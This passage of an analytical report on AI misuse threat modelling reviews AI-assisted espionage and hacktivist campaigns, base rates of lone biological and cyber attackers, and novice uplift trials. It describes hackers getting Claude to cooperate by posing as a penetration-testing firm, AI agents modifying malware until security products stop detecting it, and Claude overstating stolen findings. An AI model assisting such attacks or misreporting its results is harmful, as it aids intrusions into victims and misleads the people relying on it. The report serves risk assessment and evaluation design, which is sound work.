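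A developer that tests only for help to a "well-resourced state" would probably set very hard hacking tasks, which are irrelevant to the remote workers. If a developer treats Conti as a mid-level criminal group, it might assume the police can deter it. Where arrest is unlikely, stopping the payments or banning the gang's AI accounts matters more. Adding two lines to a profile, on who protects the attacker and what the attacker counts as success, would capture most of the difference.

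### The suspected Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it calls GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The hackers chose the targets and built the software that coordinated many copies of Claude. They also approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes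 reviewing and approving the results.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The company inferred Claude's share from the pace and pattern of requests, which don't show how long people had spent building the system beforehand. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its claims.

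Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it published no evidence that would let outsiders check. The hackers apparently handed their access to other teams, which suggests a larger organisation. Either government officers or a contractor such as i-Soon might work this way.

### The Russian operation of 2026

Anthropic gave more of its reasoning about GTG-20006, a spying operation it described in September 2026. The targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers were especially interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how it was built.

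The people behind GTG-20006 directed the break-ins and stepped in mainly to improve the automated procedures. AI set up the websites and emails used to deceive victims, ran commands inside their systems, and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, and if they had, AI agents altered the malware until they no longer did. Attackers normally need time to replace a tool that defenders have learned to recognise, and automation could remove much of that delay.

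Anthropic links the operation to Russia because one operator spoke Russian and the methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. It also says its conclusion is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July. This is better evidence than Anthropic offered for GTG-1002, but it doesn't show whether the operators were intelligence officers or contractors.

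AI may make it harder to tell whether a state is behind an attack. Investigators used to treat sophisticated methods as a sign of a state, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. What the attacker steals can still be a clue, because the design of an unannounced drone is worth more to an army at war than to a ransomware gang.

### The undergraduates in Changsha

Another group in the September report, GTG-10007, is hard to classify. Anthropic identified two Chinese undergraduates as members of a larger group, probably based in Changsha, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes GTG-10007 as just the two students. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

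The group had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product. Other AI agents collected public documents about foreign armed forces on a fixed schedule. The group targeted about fifty organisations in all, including foreign government agencies.

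Anthropic calls this espionage, and the document collection matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but the company named no state sponsor. Under Maurer's definition, a hacker is a proxy only if someone who benefits from the hacking knowingly enables it, and nothing Anthropic published shows that any official knew about the group.

The choice of victims makes state sponsorship less likely. Anthropic says the members' own hands-on break-ins were all against targets in China, which hackers tolerated by the Chinese state are supposed to avoid. Perhaps they were practising, building a portfolio for employers, or collecting flaws and data to sell later, as i-Soon allegedly did. A profile limited to sponsored hackers would leave this group out, although the group's discoveries could end up with a ministry, a criminal gang or the makers of the flawed products.

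### Do skilled states gain much from AI?

AI might matter least to governments, which already employ some of the world's best hackers. The example of GTG-1002 gives this view some support, because the group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools and apparently failed to get into most of its targets. A government can also run a downloadable model on its own computers, so blocking its access to a commercial one may not hinder it much.

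But skilled people may use AI for reasons other than gaining skill. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) argues similarly that if governments have better hackers than their proxies do, something other than skill must explain why they use proxies. For AI, the most likely explanation is that it saves labour. Mannan reports that some governments struggle to recruit enough people for their hacking units, and even a well-staffed agency has limited working hours.

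Suppose an agency has 4,000 hours of skilled labour a month and each break-in takes 100 hours, so it can manage 40 a month. If AI did 80% of the work, each break-in would take 20 hours of human time and the same staff could manage 200. If checking the AI's work added ten hours to each, they could still manage 133, more than three times the original number. The gain would be smaller if the agency ran short of analysts to read the stolen material or of targets worth spying on.

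The known cases fit this account, though none includes a comparison with the same hackers working without AI. Anthropic's 2025 threat report also described a suspected Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. The group already knew how to attack several kinds of systems, yet it used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories of activity in MITRE ATT&CK.

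Anthropic concludes that intent, rather than sophistication, now separates state hackers from criminals. That goes too far, because a government can still offer protection, steady funding and years to carry out an operation, which an AI model can't. The conclusion is more convincing as a warning to people who test AI models. Checking whether a model can supply knowledge that a state's experts lack will miss most of the model's benefit to them, which is being able to do the same work many more times.

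Using Claude exposed the hackers behind GTG-1002, because it sent their work through an American company's computers. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and warning victims. Unless the hackers were careless, they must have thought Claude's help was worth the risk.

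## How rare lone ideological attackers are

A lone ideological attacker is someone who plans and acts alone for a political, religious or similar cause. Many discussions of AI and biological weapons focus on this kind of attacker. Knowing the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a defined population over a defined period, helps in judging how much effort to devote to the threat. Researchers have records covering more than a century, but they disagree about which events to count.

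### Four characteristics that rarely coincide

A "lone-wolf bioterrorist" acts alone, acts for a cause, wants to kill a great many people, and uses a biological weapon. A hacker of the same kind would use a cyberattack instead. People often treat evidence about one of these traits as evidence about all four, for example by citing a rise in lone knife attacks as a reason to worry about anthrax.

| Attacker | Alone? | For a cause? | Sought mass death? | Biological or cyber means? |
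|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990s | No, a large cult | Yes, religious | Yes | Tried biological, killed with a chemical |
| Rajneeshees, United States, 1984 | No, a cult | Yes, religious and local politics | No, wanted to make voters ill | Biological |
| R.I.S.E., United States, 1972 | No, a small group | Yes | Yes, most of humanity | Biological, never used |
| Bruce Ivins, United States, 2001 | Yes, according to the FBI | Unclear | Apparently not | Biological |
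| Anders Breivik, Norway, 2011 | Yes | Yes, far right | Yes | Neither, a bomb and guns |
| Hacktivist GTG-50029, Europe, 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic | Yes, political | No | Cyber |

None of the six has all four characteristics. Aum Shinrikyo comes close, but its members included skilled scientists and it had resources comparable to some governments'. According to *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), the cult tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but there is no evidence that it produced either. Its attack on the Tokyo underground used sarin, a nerve gas.

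The Rajneeshees contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella to keep residents from voting in a local election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

Ivins is the hardest to classify. He was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, and the FBI concluded that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The FBI suggested that he feared for the future of his work on an anthrax vaccine, which would be a professional motive rather than a political one, although the letters were written to look like the work of Islamists. Some of them told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that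 the sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

### How alone lone attackers are

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) attributes 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the previous five years to lone attackers, and finds that they were three times as likely as groups to carry out their plans.

Lone attackers matter much less worldwide than in the West. Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025, of whom 57, or about 1%, were in the West. Most of the others died in countries at war, often in attacks by large organisations such as Islamic State. Even in the West, lone attackers' share of attacks can differ from their share of deaths. Two men carried out the Bondi Beach shooting in Australia, which accounted for 15 of the 57 deaths.

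Lone attackers also tend to kill fewer people per attack. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, cite averages of 0.62 deaths per lone attack and about 1.60 per group attack. They also cite research in which lone attackers completed their plans less often than groups, the opposite of the Institute's finding. The studies cover different places and years, so acting alone may have become more of an advantage recently, or may help most where police watch extremist groups closely.

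Many of these people were alone only in the sense that they carried out their attacks by themselves. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no uniform profile. The attackers regularly dealt with a wider movement, and their attacks were rarely sudden. In 64% of the cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit an act of terrorism.

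Schuurman and colleagues looked more closely at 55 cases, 43 of them from the same list. Most of the attackers were poor at keeping secrets and gave themselves away months or even years in advance. Most also depended on other people to keep them motivated or help them acquire the means to attack. But the researchers chose cases with plenty of information about the preparations. Attackers who confide in nobody leave less evidence, so the study may overstate how often lone attackers talk.

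If an AI model replaced some of the help that attackers now get from friends and fellow extremists, fewer people could notice and report a plot. A test that only measures whether the model improves the attacker's technical results would miss this effect.

### What counts as a biological attack

Carus defines bioterrorism as the threat or use of biological agents by people with political, religious, ecological or other ideological aims. A biocrime has a motive such as revenge or money. Many official definitions of terrorism also require an attempt to intimidate a government or society. Carus omits this requirement because some attackers want mass death for its own sake and others hope nobody will realise an attack has taken place.

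Carus investigated 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century. Leaving aside covert action by governments, there was enough evidence to confirm 180.

| Furthest stage reached | Terrorist | Criminal | Motive unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an agent or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired one | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or perpetrated a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
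| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Three quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes, many of them anthrax hoaxes from the 1990s. How common bioterrorism sounds depends on which cases are counted. There are 180 in total, but only 27 were terrorist cases, and only one of those, the Rajneeshees' attack, is known to have hurt anybody.

The five terrorist cases of use or attempted use all involved groups, and most had little in common with the scenarios that worry AI developers. Besides the two cults, the groups were the Polish resistance in the Second World War, the Mau Mau independence movement in Kenya, which apparently poisoned cattle, and Dark Harvest. Dark Harvest dumped soil at Porton Down, the British government's chemical and biological research site, to protest against the anthrax that a wartime weapons test had left on a Scottish island. The soil was contaminated but very unlikely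 to harm anyone.

*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a more recent University of Maryland database of 517 events between 1990 and 2017 in which non-state groups or individuals pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only 224 of these involved actual use, according to *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents turn to such weapons. The rest were only plots or attempts to obtain materials.

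Its successor covers 593 events up to June 2024. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, counts 284 attacks or attempted attacks among them. Of these, 28 were biological, or about 0.8 a year. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin, which is a poison produced by a living thing, such as ricin from castor beans. A toxin can kill the person who swallows or inhales it, but unlike some germs it can't spread from one victim to the next, so a person who makes ricin has not come close to starting an epidemic.

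The Global Terrorism Database, which covers all kinds of terrorism, gives a similar rate. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after Covid, found 38 biological incidents among the database's more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 to 2019, which is 0.02% of the total, or about 0.8 a year. Another count from the same database and years came to 33 incidents, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. The Rajneeshees alone would account for 751 of those injuries.

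Incident counts can overstate the number of attackers. Several letters from one person can appear as several attacks, and Chinese authorities blamed a single group for 22 of the events in Binder's database, all in 1998. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 article, reports estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year for terrorism and ordinary crime combined. It uses a working assumption of one a year, killing up to tens of people. Different definitions probably explain most of the tenfold range, since a count that includes hoaxes will be much higher than one that requires an actual germ or toxin.

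### Most loners with such weapons had no cause

Few of the people who pursued these weapons for a cause acted alone. An earlier version of the Maryland database had 458 events from 1990 to 2011. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* attributes 14% of them (about 64) to individuals and small cells with no ties to a larger organisation. Their plots became attacks 51% of the time, compared with 42% for formal organisations.

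This doesn't mean that loners were more capable. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found that loners' plots were cruder and smaller, and that loners seemed to choose projects within their abilities. Lone plots that fail early may also go unnoticed more often than an organisation's, which would raise loners' apparent success rate.

Binder's figures on individuals are more revealing because they include ordinary criminals. They cover 541 people since 1932 who used or tried to use chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives, 21 had unknown motives, and only 27 had an identified ideology, mostly Islamist or far right. Twelve of the individuals killed at least five people each, 203 in all, and all twelve had criminal motives.

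"Criminal" here doesn't necessarily mean profit-driven. Some of these attackers poisoned members of the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. In a smaller collection of 71 criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, individuals committed 87%, and all the biological cases involved toxins. Binder judges that four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 were plainly criminal rather than ideological.

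The figures are skewed heavily toward the United States, where more than a third of the 541 people operated. Binder attributes the skew mainly to the openness of American courts. Still, a great many lone ideologues would have to be missing from the data on other countries to reverse a ratio of five to one.

A profile based on terrorists would therefore miss most of the loners who have tried to use these weapons. Many developers avoid this mistake, perhaps by accident, because their frameworks describe a novice's education but not a motive. The missing motive is more of a problem for anyone trying to find such people, since an embittered laboratory worker may never visit an extremist website. Binder found that sophisticated biological work was extremely uncommon and occurred only in criminal cases involving insiders, who already had access to the materials or facilities.

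### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Terrorist deaths in the West nearly quadrupled in 2025, but the attackers used ordinary weapons in the cases the Institute for Economics & Peace highlights. A man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans in January. Gunmen killed two Israeli embassy employees in Washington, the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah, and 15 people at Bondi Beach.

This shows which weapons the deadliest recent attackers chose, but it doesn't establish that nobody was working on a biological weapon, because a list of prominent killings leaves out plots that the police stopped. Binder's data can't supply those missing plots, because they end in June 2024.

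A label such as "bioterrorist" can explain little about an attacker. In January 2025 Axel Rudakubana, a British teenager who had acted alone, pleaded guilty to murdering three girls at a dance class in Southport and to producing ricin, a biological toxin. He had killed the girls with a knife, and there was no evidence that he had used the ricin on anybody. Prosecutors did not identify an ideology. His case would therefore not appear in a strict count of either biological or ideological attacks.

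Children and adolescents accounted for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, three times their share in 2021. Security services foiled 97% of the plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68% of those involving only adults. Investigators are therefore finding more people who resemble the novice in developers' threat models, but so far they have stopped most of them.

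### Hacktivists

Hacktivism, which is hacking for a political or social cause, is common, and much of it is only a nuisance. Hacktivists flood a website with traffic until it stops working, replace its front page with a slogan, or publish embarrassing emails. They usually want publicity, so they announce what they have done.

Destructive attacks by one person acting for a cause are much harder to find. Perhaps the best-known case of a lone hacker doing physical damage had a personal motive. In 2000, an Australian who had failed to get a job with a local council took control of its sewage system and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. He had worked for the company that installed the controls, so he was an insider with a grudge, like many of the lone poisoners in Binder's data.

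The most detailed recent case of a lone hacktivist comes from Anthropic, which calls the attacker GTG-50029. In the spring of 2026, this French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. One political campaign service lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

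The hacktivist combined this material with data from older leaks and built a search service on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the political movement the hacktivist opposed. The campaign lasted a month and used stolen access to AI accounts.

Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled this person was before using Claude, although it presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers. Capable hacktivists existed long before Claude. In 2015, a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, published about 400 gigabytes of its files and claimed to have worked alone. The newer case stands out for its breadth, because one person targeted dozens of organisations and wrote the software to exploit what they had stolen.

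A test based on deaths or financial losses would not measure the damage well. Anthropic reports no deaths from the attack, and the hacktivist did not demand a ransom. But anyone who wants to threaten the victims can now find their political views and personal details.

### Extremists use less AI than criminals do

Extremists have mostly used AI to translate, produce propaganda and, more recently, plan attacks. Neves (2026) concludes in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that extremists remain "significantly behind" cybercriminals in how skilfully and widely they use AI. The paper draws on monitoring of extremist channels by Moonshot, a company that studies online threats. Some of the examples are modest. Sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws don't apply to them, share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions and ask a chatbot for legal advice. Islamic State supporters have asked one another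 how to use chatbots without safeguards.

Neves expects the gap to narrow, because some people are involved in both cybercrime and extremism. The best example is the Com, a loose online network that includes hackers, groups that blackmail children into sexual acts, and people who encourage violence for its own sake. Sellers in its channels offer AI tools that find a target's personal details or search databases for victims. An extremist can buy such a tool instead of learning to build one, just as newcomers to cybercrime can buy ransomware.

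The evidence consists mainly of posts and advertisements, which show what sellers offer but not how many extremists buy it or whether it works. Much of the excitement may lead to nothing, as with the criminal chatbots that Hughes and colleagues studied. The network is certainly dangerous, and Neves cites at least 5,040 people or organisations harmed in cases connected with it over five years. Many of its members seem to want status among their peers, so they fit neither the ideological profile nor the profit-driven one.

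### What a run of quiet years can prove

If nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack, it is tempting to conclude that nobody will. A simple calculation shows how far the evidence goes. Suppose that attacks happen at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is:

e^(−rn)

The higher the rate, the more surprising a quiet period would be. At some rate, the chance of n quiet years falls to 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/n, which is almost exactly:

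r = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate.

Binder found that every biological attack or attempt since 2011 used a toxin, so there were no ideological attacks or attempts using a germ in the 12.5 years from the start of 2012 to the end of June 2024. The 95% upper bound on their rate is therefore 3/12.5, or 0.24 a year. Even if the true rate had been that high, about one every four years, there would still have been a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in that period.

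The true rate could be far below this bound, but the record alone can't show that it is. It would take 300 years without an attack to lower the bound to one attack a century. The figure of 0.24 is also somewhat too low, because the count begins just after the last known attack, and a starting point chosen that way guarantees a quiet period.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes all the years were alike. Suppose AI changed conditions so much at the start of 2025, the year several developers strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse, that earlier years are no longer comparable. By December 2026 there would be less than two years of comparable data, and even with no attacks in that time, the upper bound would be more than 1.5 attacks a year. That is higher than most estimates of the historical rate for biological incidents of every kind, so we would learn almost nothing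 from it.

The older record is still somewhat useful, since people's reasons for wanting to spread a disease probably haven't changed as fast as AI has. One option is to keep the old bound and multiply it by a guess at the effect of AI. If AI tripled the rate, the bound would rise from 0.24 to 0.72. The guess has to be based on other evidence, such as laboratory trials with novices, because the older record can't show the effect of AI.

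At the end of 2000, Carus's study showed no confirmed death from bioterrorism in the previous hundred years. The rule of three would have put the upper bound on the chance of a deadly attack at about 3% a year. Within twelve months, the anthrax letters had killed five people. Whether those deaths count as bioterrorism depends on what Ivins wanted, if he was the sender, but they show that a deadly attack can come the year after a century with no confirmed deaths.

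### Plots nobody noticed

The Maryland databases rely on public sources, so they include only what journalists, courts or officials have disclosed. If half of all attempts with germs never became public, the upper bound in the example would double to 0.48 a year. Carus notes that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret. The Rajneeshees almost succeeded, because the authorities took about a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate.

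Abandoned plots are even easier to miss. Binder lists 32 cases in which plotters gave up on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional one. Some people who killed with guns or bombs may have first considered using a germ or poison and never told anybody. If so, interest in these weapons is more common than the figures suggest, though these cases would also show that people with that interest often settle for other weapons.

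Secrecy matters less for the worst attacks, because people would notice thousands of deaths from an unusual disease even if investigators needed months to work out the cause.

### When the average hides the worst case

Casualties from terrorism are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme attacks account for a large share of the total. Breivik killed 77 people, about as many as 124 lone attacks would kill at the average of 0.62 deaths per attack that Schuurman and colleagues cite. No one could have foreseen his attack from Norway's average the day before.

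Death tolls from biological attacks could vary much more, because some diseases spread. Suppose, for illustration, that one biological attack in 200 kills 100,000 people and each of the others kills one. The true average is about 501 deaths per attack. But somebody who looked at 28 attacks, the number in Binder's database, would have an 87% chance (0.995^28) of seeing no catastrophe and concluding that the average was one.

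Twenty-eight attacks without a disaster are consistent with a one in 200 chance of disaster, but also with one in 20,000 or zero, so people who fear a catastrophe can't use them to argue for the highest figure. To choose between these figures, we need to know what stopped the people who tried, and whether an AI model could have supplied what they lacked.

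## Whether skill or will limits biological attacks

Biological attacks may be rare because hardly anybody wants to kill thousands of strangers, or because the few who want to can't make a suitable weapon. If will is the limit, an AI model that teaches laboratory skills would add few attacks, because most of the people it taught would have no wish to attack anyone. If skill is the limit, the same model could enable attacks that only a lack of skill has prevented.

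Many people who work on AI risk hold the second view. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of biological attacks mostly to technological limits. Its author thinks many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

If skill limits biological attacks, the record should include a number of determined people who tried and failed. If will is the limit, attempts of any kind should be rare, even among people with the right training. The record fits both explanations to some degree. Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly and failed, but trained biologists have almost never attacked anyone.

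The small number of attempts doesn't prove that few people want to carry out biological attacks, though. According to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, the most common explanation among specialists is that such attacks are technically difficult and that people rarely try partly for that reason. Someone who expects to fail with a biological weapon may choose a gun instead, so difficulty can reduce the number of attempts even among people who want to attack.

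### Why well-funded programmes failed

Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of both will and money. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. It failed several times with biological agents before it gave up on them and made sarin.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but can't fully write down. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists in Russia designed it and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't produce it until a team of the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, staff and conditions took three more years, and the whole effort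 took five.

Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not be aware of it. Some belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team splits up. Some lies in how an organisation divides and supervises its work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that instructions from an AI model are just another written document, and that a beginner can't tell when they are wrong.

Secrecy makes all this harder. Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), found that the same problems held back Aum Shinrikyo and the small South African state programme, and that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge inside it. She also writes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead a programme to stop work, move equipment and perhaps destroy some stocks.

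These failures are only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, bad organisation delayed the Soviet programme, but the state was patient and the programme eventually succeeded. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, cite a report that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, despite rigid planning and even faked results. Second, the difficulty of mass production matters less for a contagious disease, because the disease multiplies in its victims.

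Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical chemistry. It is weaker evidence about biology, where living material can die or become contaminated at any stage. It also doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

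The Soviet programme also separated skill from will. According to Anthropic, it employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A few officials set the programme's purpose and relied on these researchers for skill. A loner has never had that option, but an AI model might now provide the skilled help.

### How numbers, skill and intent combine

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a simple model to examine who is most likely to cause a biological disaster. In the model, an attacker has to complete a chain of independent steps. The chance of completing each step follows an S-shaped curve: it is low for weak actors, rises steeply with an actor's power and levels off near certainty. There are a great many weak actors and a few strong ones.

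If we add intent, the expected number of successful attacks from a group is:

number of actors × share who intend it × pⁿ

p is the group's chance of completing one step, and n is the number of steps. The table uses invented figures for a million weak actors, each with a 10% chance at every step, and ten powerful ones, each with a 90% chance. It assumes for now that all of them try.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, powerful actors |
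|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |

The attacker would almost certainly be powerful if the attack took ten steps and weak if it took three. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. A technology that removes a few steps can therefore change which attackers matter most, even if the remaining steps are as hard as before.

Intent can reverse the result again, because a large group of weak actors is a serious threat only if enough of them are willing to attack. If one in a million weak actors and one in ten powerful actors want to attack, then even with three steps the weak group produces 0.001 expected attacks and the powerful group 0.73.

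The steps may not be equally hard, in which case the hardest one limits how many actors can succeed. If weak actors have a one in 10,000 chance at one step, no more than 100 of the million can succeed on average, however much AI helps them with the other steps. Montague (2023), in a reply to the paper, treats this as the main threat to its conclusion. Montague reads Sandberg and Nelson as saying that weak actors together pose most of the danger, but in their abstract they claim this only for short chains and expect a powerful culprit when the chain is long. The practical disagreement is therefore about how many hard steps remain and whether one is much harder than the others.

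Nelson and Rebecca Hersman have since criticized people who work on AI and biology for focusing too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on states and terrorist groups. Al Mauroni quotes their criticism in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### An estimate that includes motive

Righetti estimates the risk from such loners, defined as groups of up to five people acting without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. The report compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI helps with planning and lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. The last column below is the product of Righetti's central figures, which gives the number of people who would be both able and willing.

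| Group | People with enough money | Share who could make a virus, now and with AI | Able people who would try, per million a year | Expected number who try, per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 0.3, unchanged | 9, then 18 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 0.03, then 0.06 | 6, then 132 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 0.01, then 0.02 | 2, then 40 |

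The total rises from 17 to 190, and most of the increase comes from people with a first degree. Righetti assumes that AI affects motive as well as skill, doubling the share of less-trained people who would try. If AI improved only skill, the total would be about 104, roughly six times the starting figure.

Righetti then assumes that practical obstacles or the police stop some attackers, and that one in five completed attacks causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, unless developers or governments add safeguards. The estimate for the AI scenario is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to nearly 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimate and gave median figures of 0.1% and 0.6%.

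The share of people who would try is the least certain number in the table, and past attacks barely narrow it. By Righetti's figures, about 30,000 PhDs can already make a virus. If that number was the same throughout the 12.5 years in which Binder's database records no attack or attempt with a germ, there were 375,000 person-years without an attempt. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is then eight attempts a year per million people with this skill. Righetti assumes 0.3 for this group, far below that bound.

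The gap between the two rates hardly matters while few people can make a virus. But if 2.2 million science graduates could make one, a yearly rate of eight attempts per million people would mean about 18 attempts a year, while Righetti's rate of 0.06 per million would mean about one every eight years. The good behaviour of today's experts is evidence that a lack of will limits attacks, but it isn't strong enough to show that spreading their skills to millions of people would be safe. Those people might also differ from the experts, who have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something suspicious.

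### Persistence

People who want to carry out a biological attack face a long period of dull and frustrating work before they are able to. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. The estimates draw on bomb plots, past biological cases and a survey of experts and forecasters. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

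These figures are uncertain, but they show why skill and will are hard to separate. If AI cut a year-long project to three months, four times as many people would persist to the end, even though no one's desire to kill had changed. Someone without enough will to finish the harder project might have enough to finish the easier one.

Attackers' lack of persistence also limits how much AI can help them. Righetti points out that a model that helps only the most persistent attackers would add few successful attacks, because there are so few such people. To add many, it would have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months.

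### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence about skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti (2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

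The participants worked on five tasks that imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease. The core of the work was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, so the trial showed no significant benefit from AI on its main measure.

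But nine successes are too few to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the five tasks in a later analysis, AI appeared to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74, a small disadvantage, to 2.62, more than a doubling. People with AI also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a higher share of people with AI reached that stage.

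The results partly support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Growing cells is supposed to be a skill that students learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices without AI and 69% of those with it managed it, so beginners can evidently learn some hands-on skills by themselves. But hardly anyone completed the whole core sequence, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task, as one would expect from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

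### Why a computer-based study found much more uplift

The study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others mentioned in the first section had a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang who proposed the six attributes) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, all done at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47 people with a scientific background and programming experience did longer tasks, each either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

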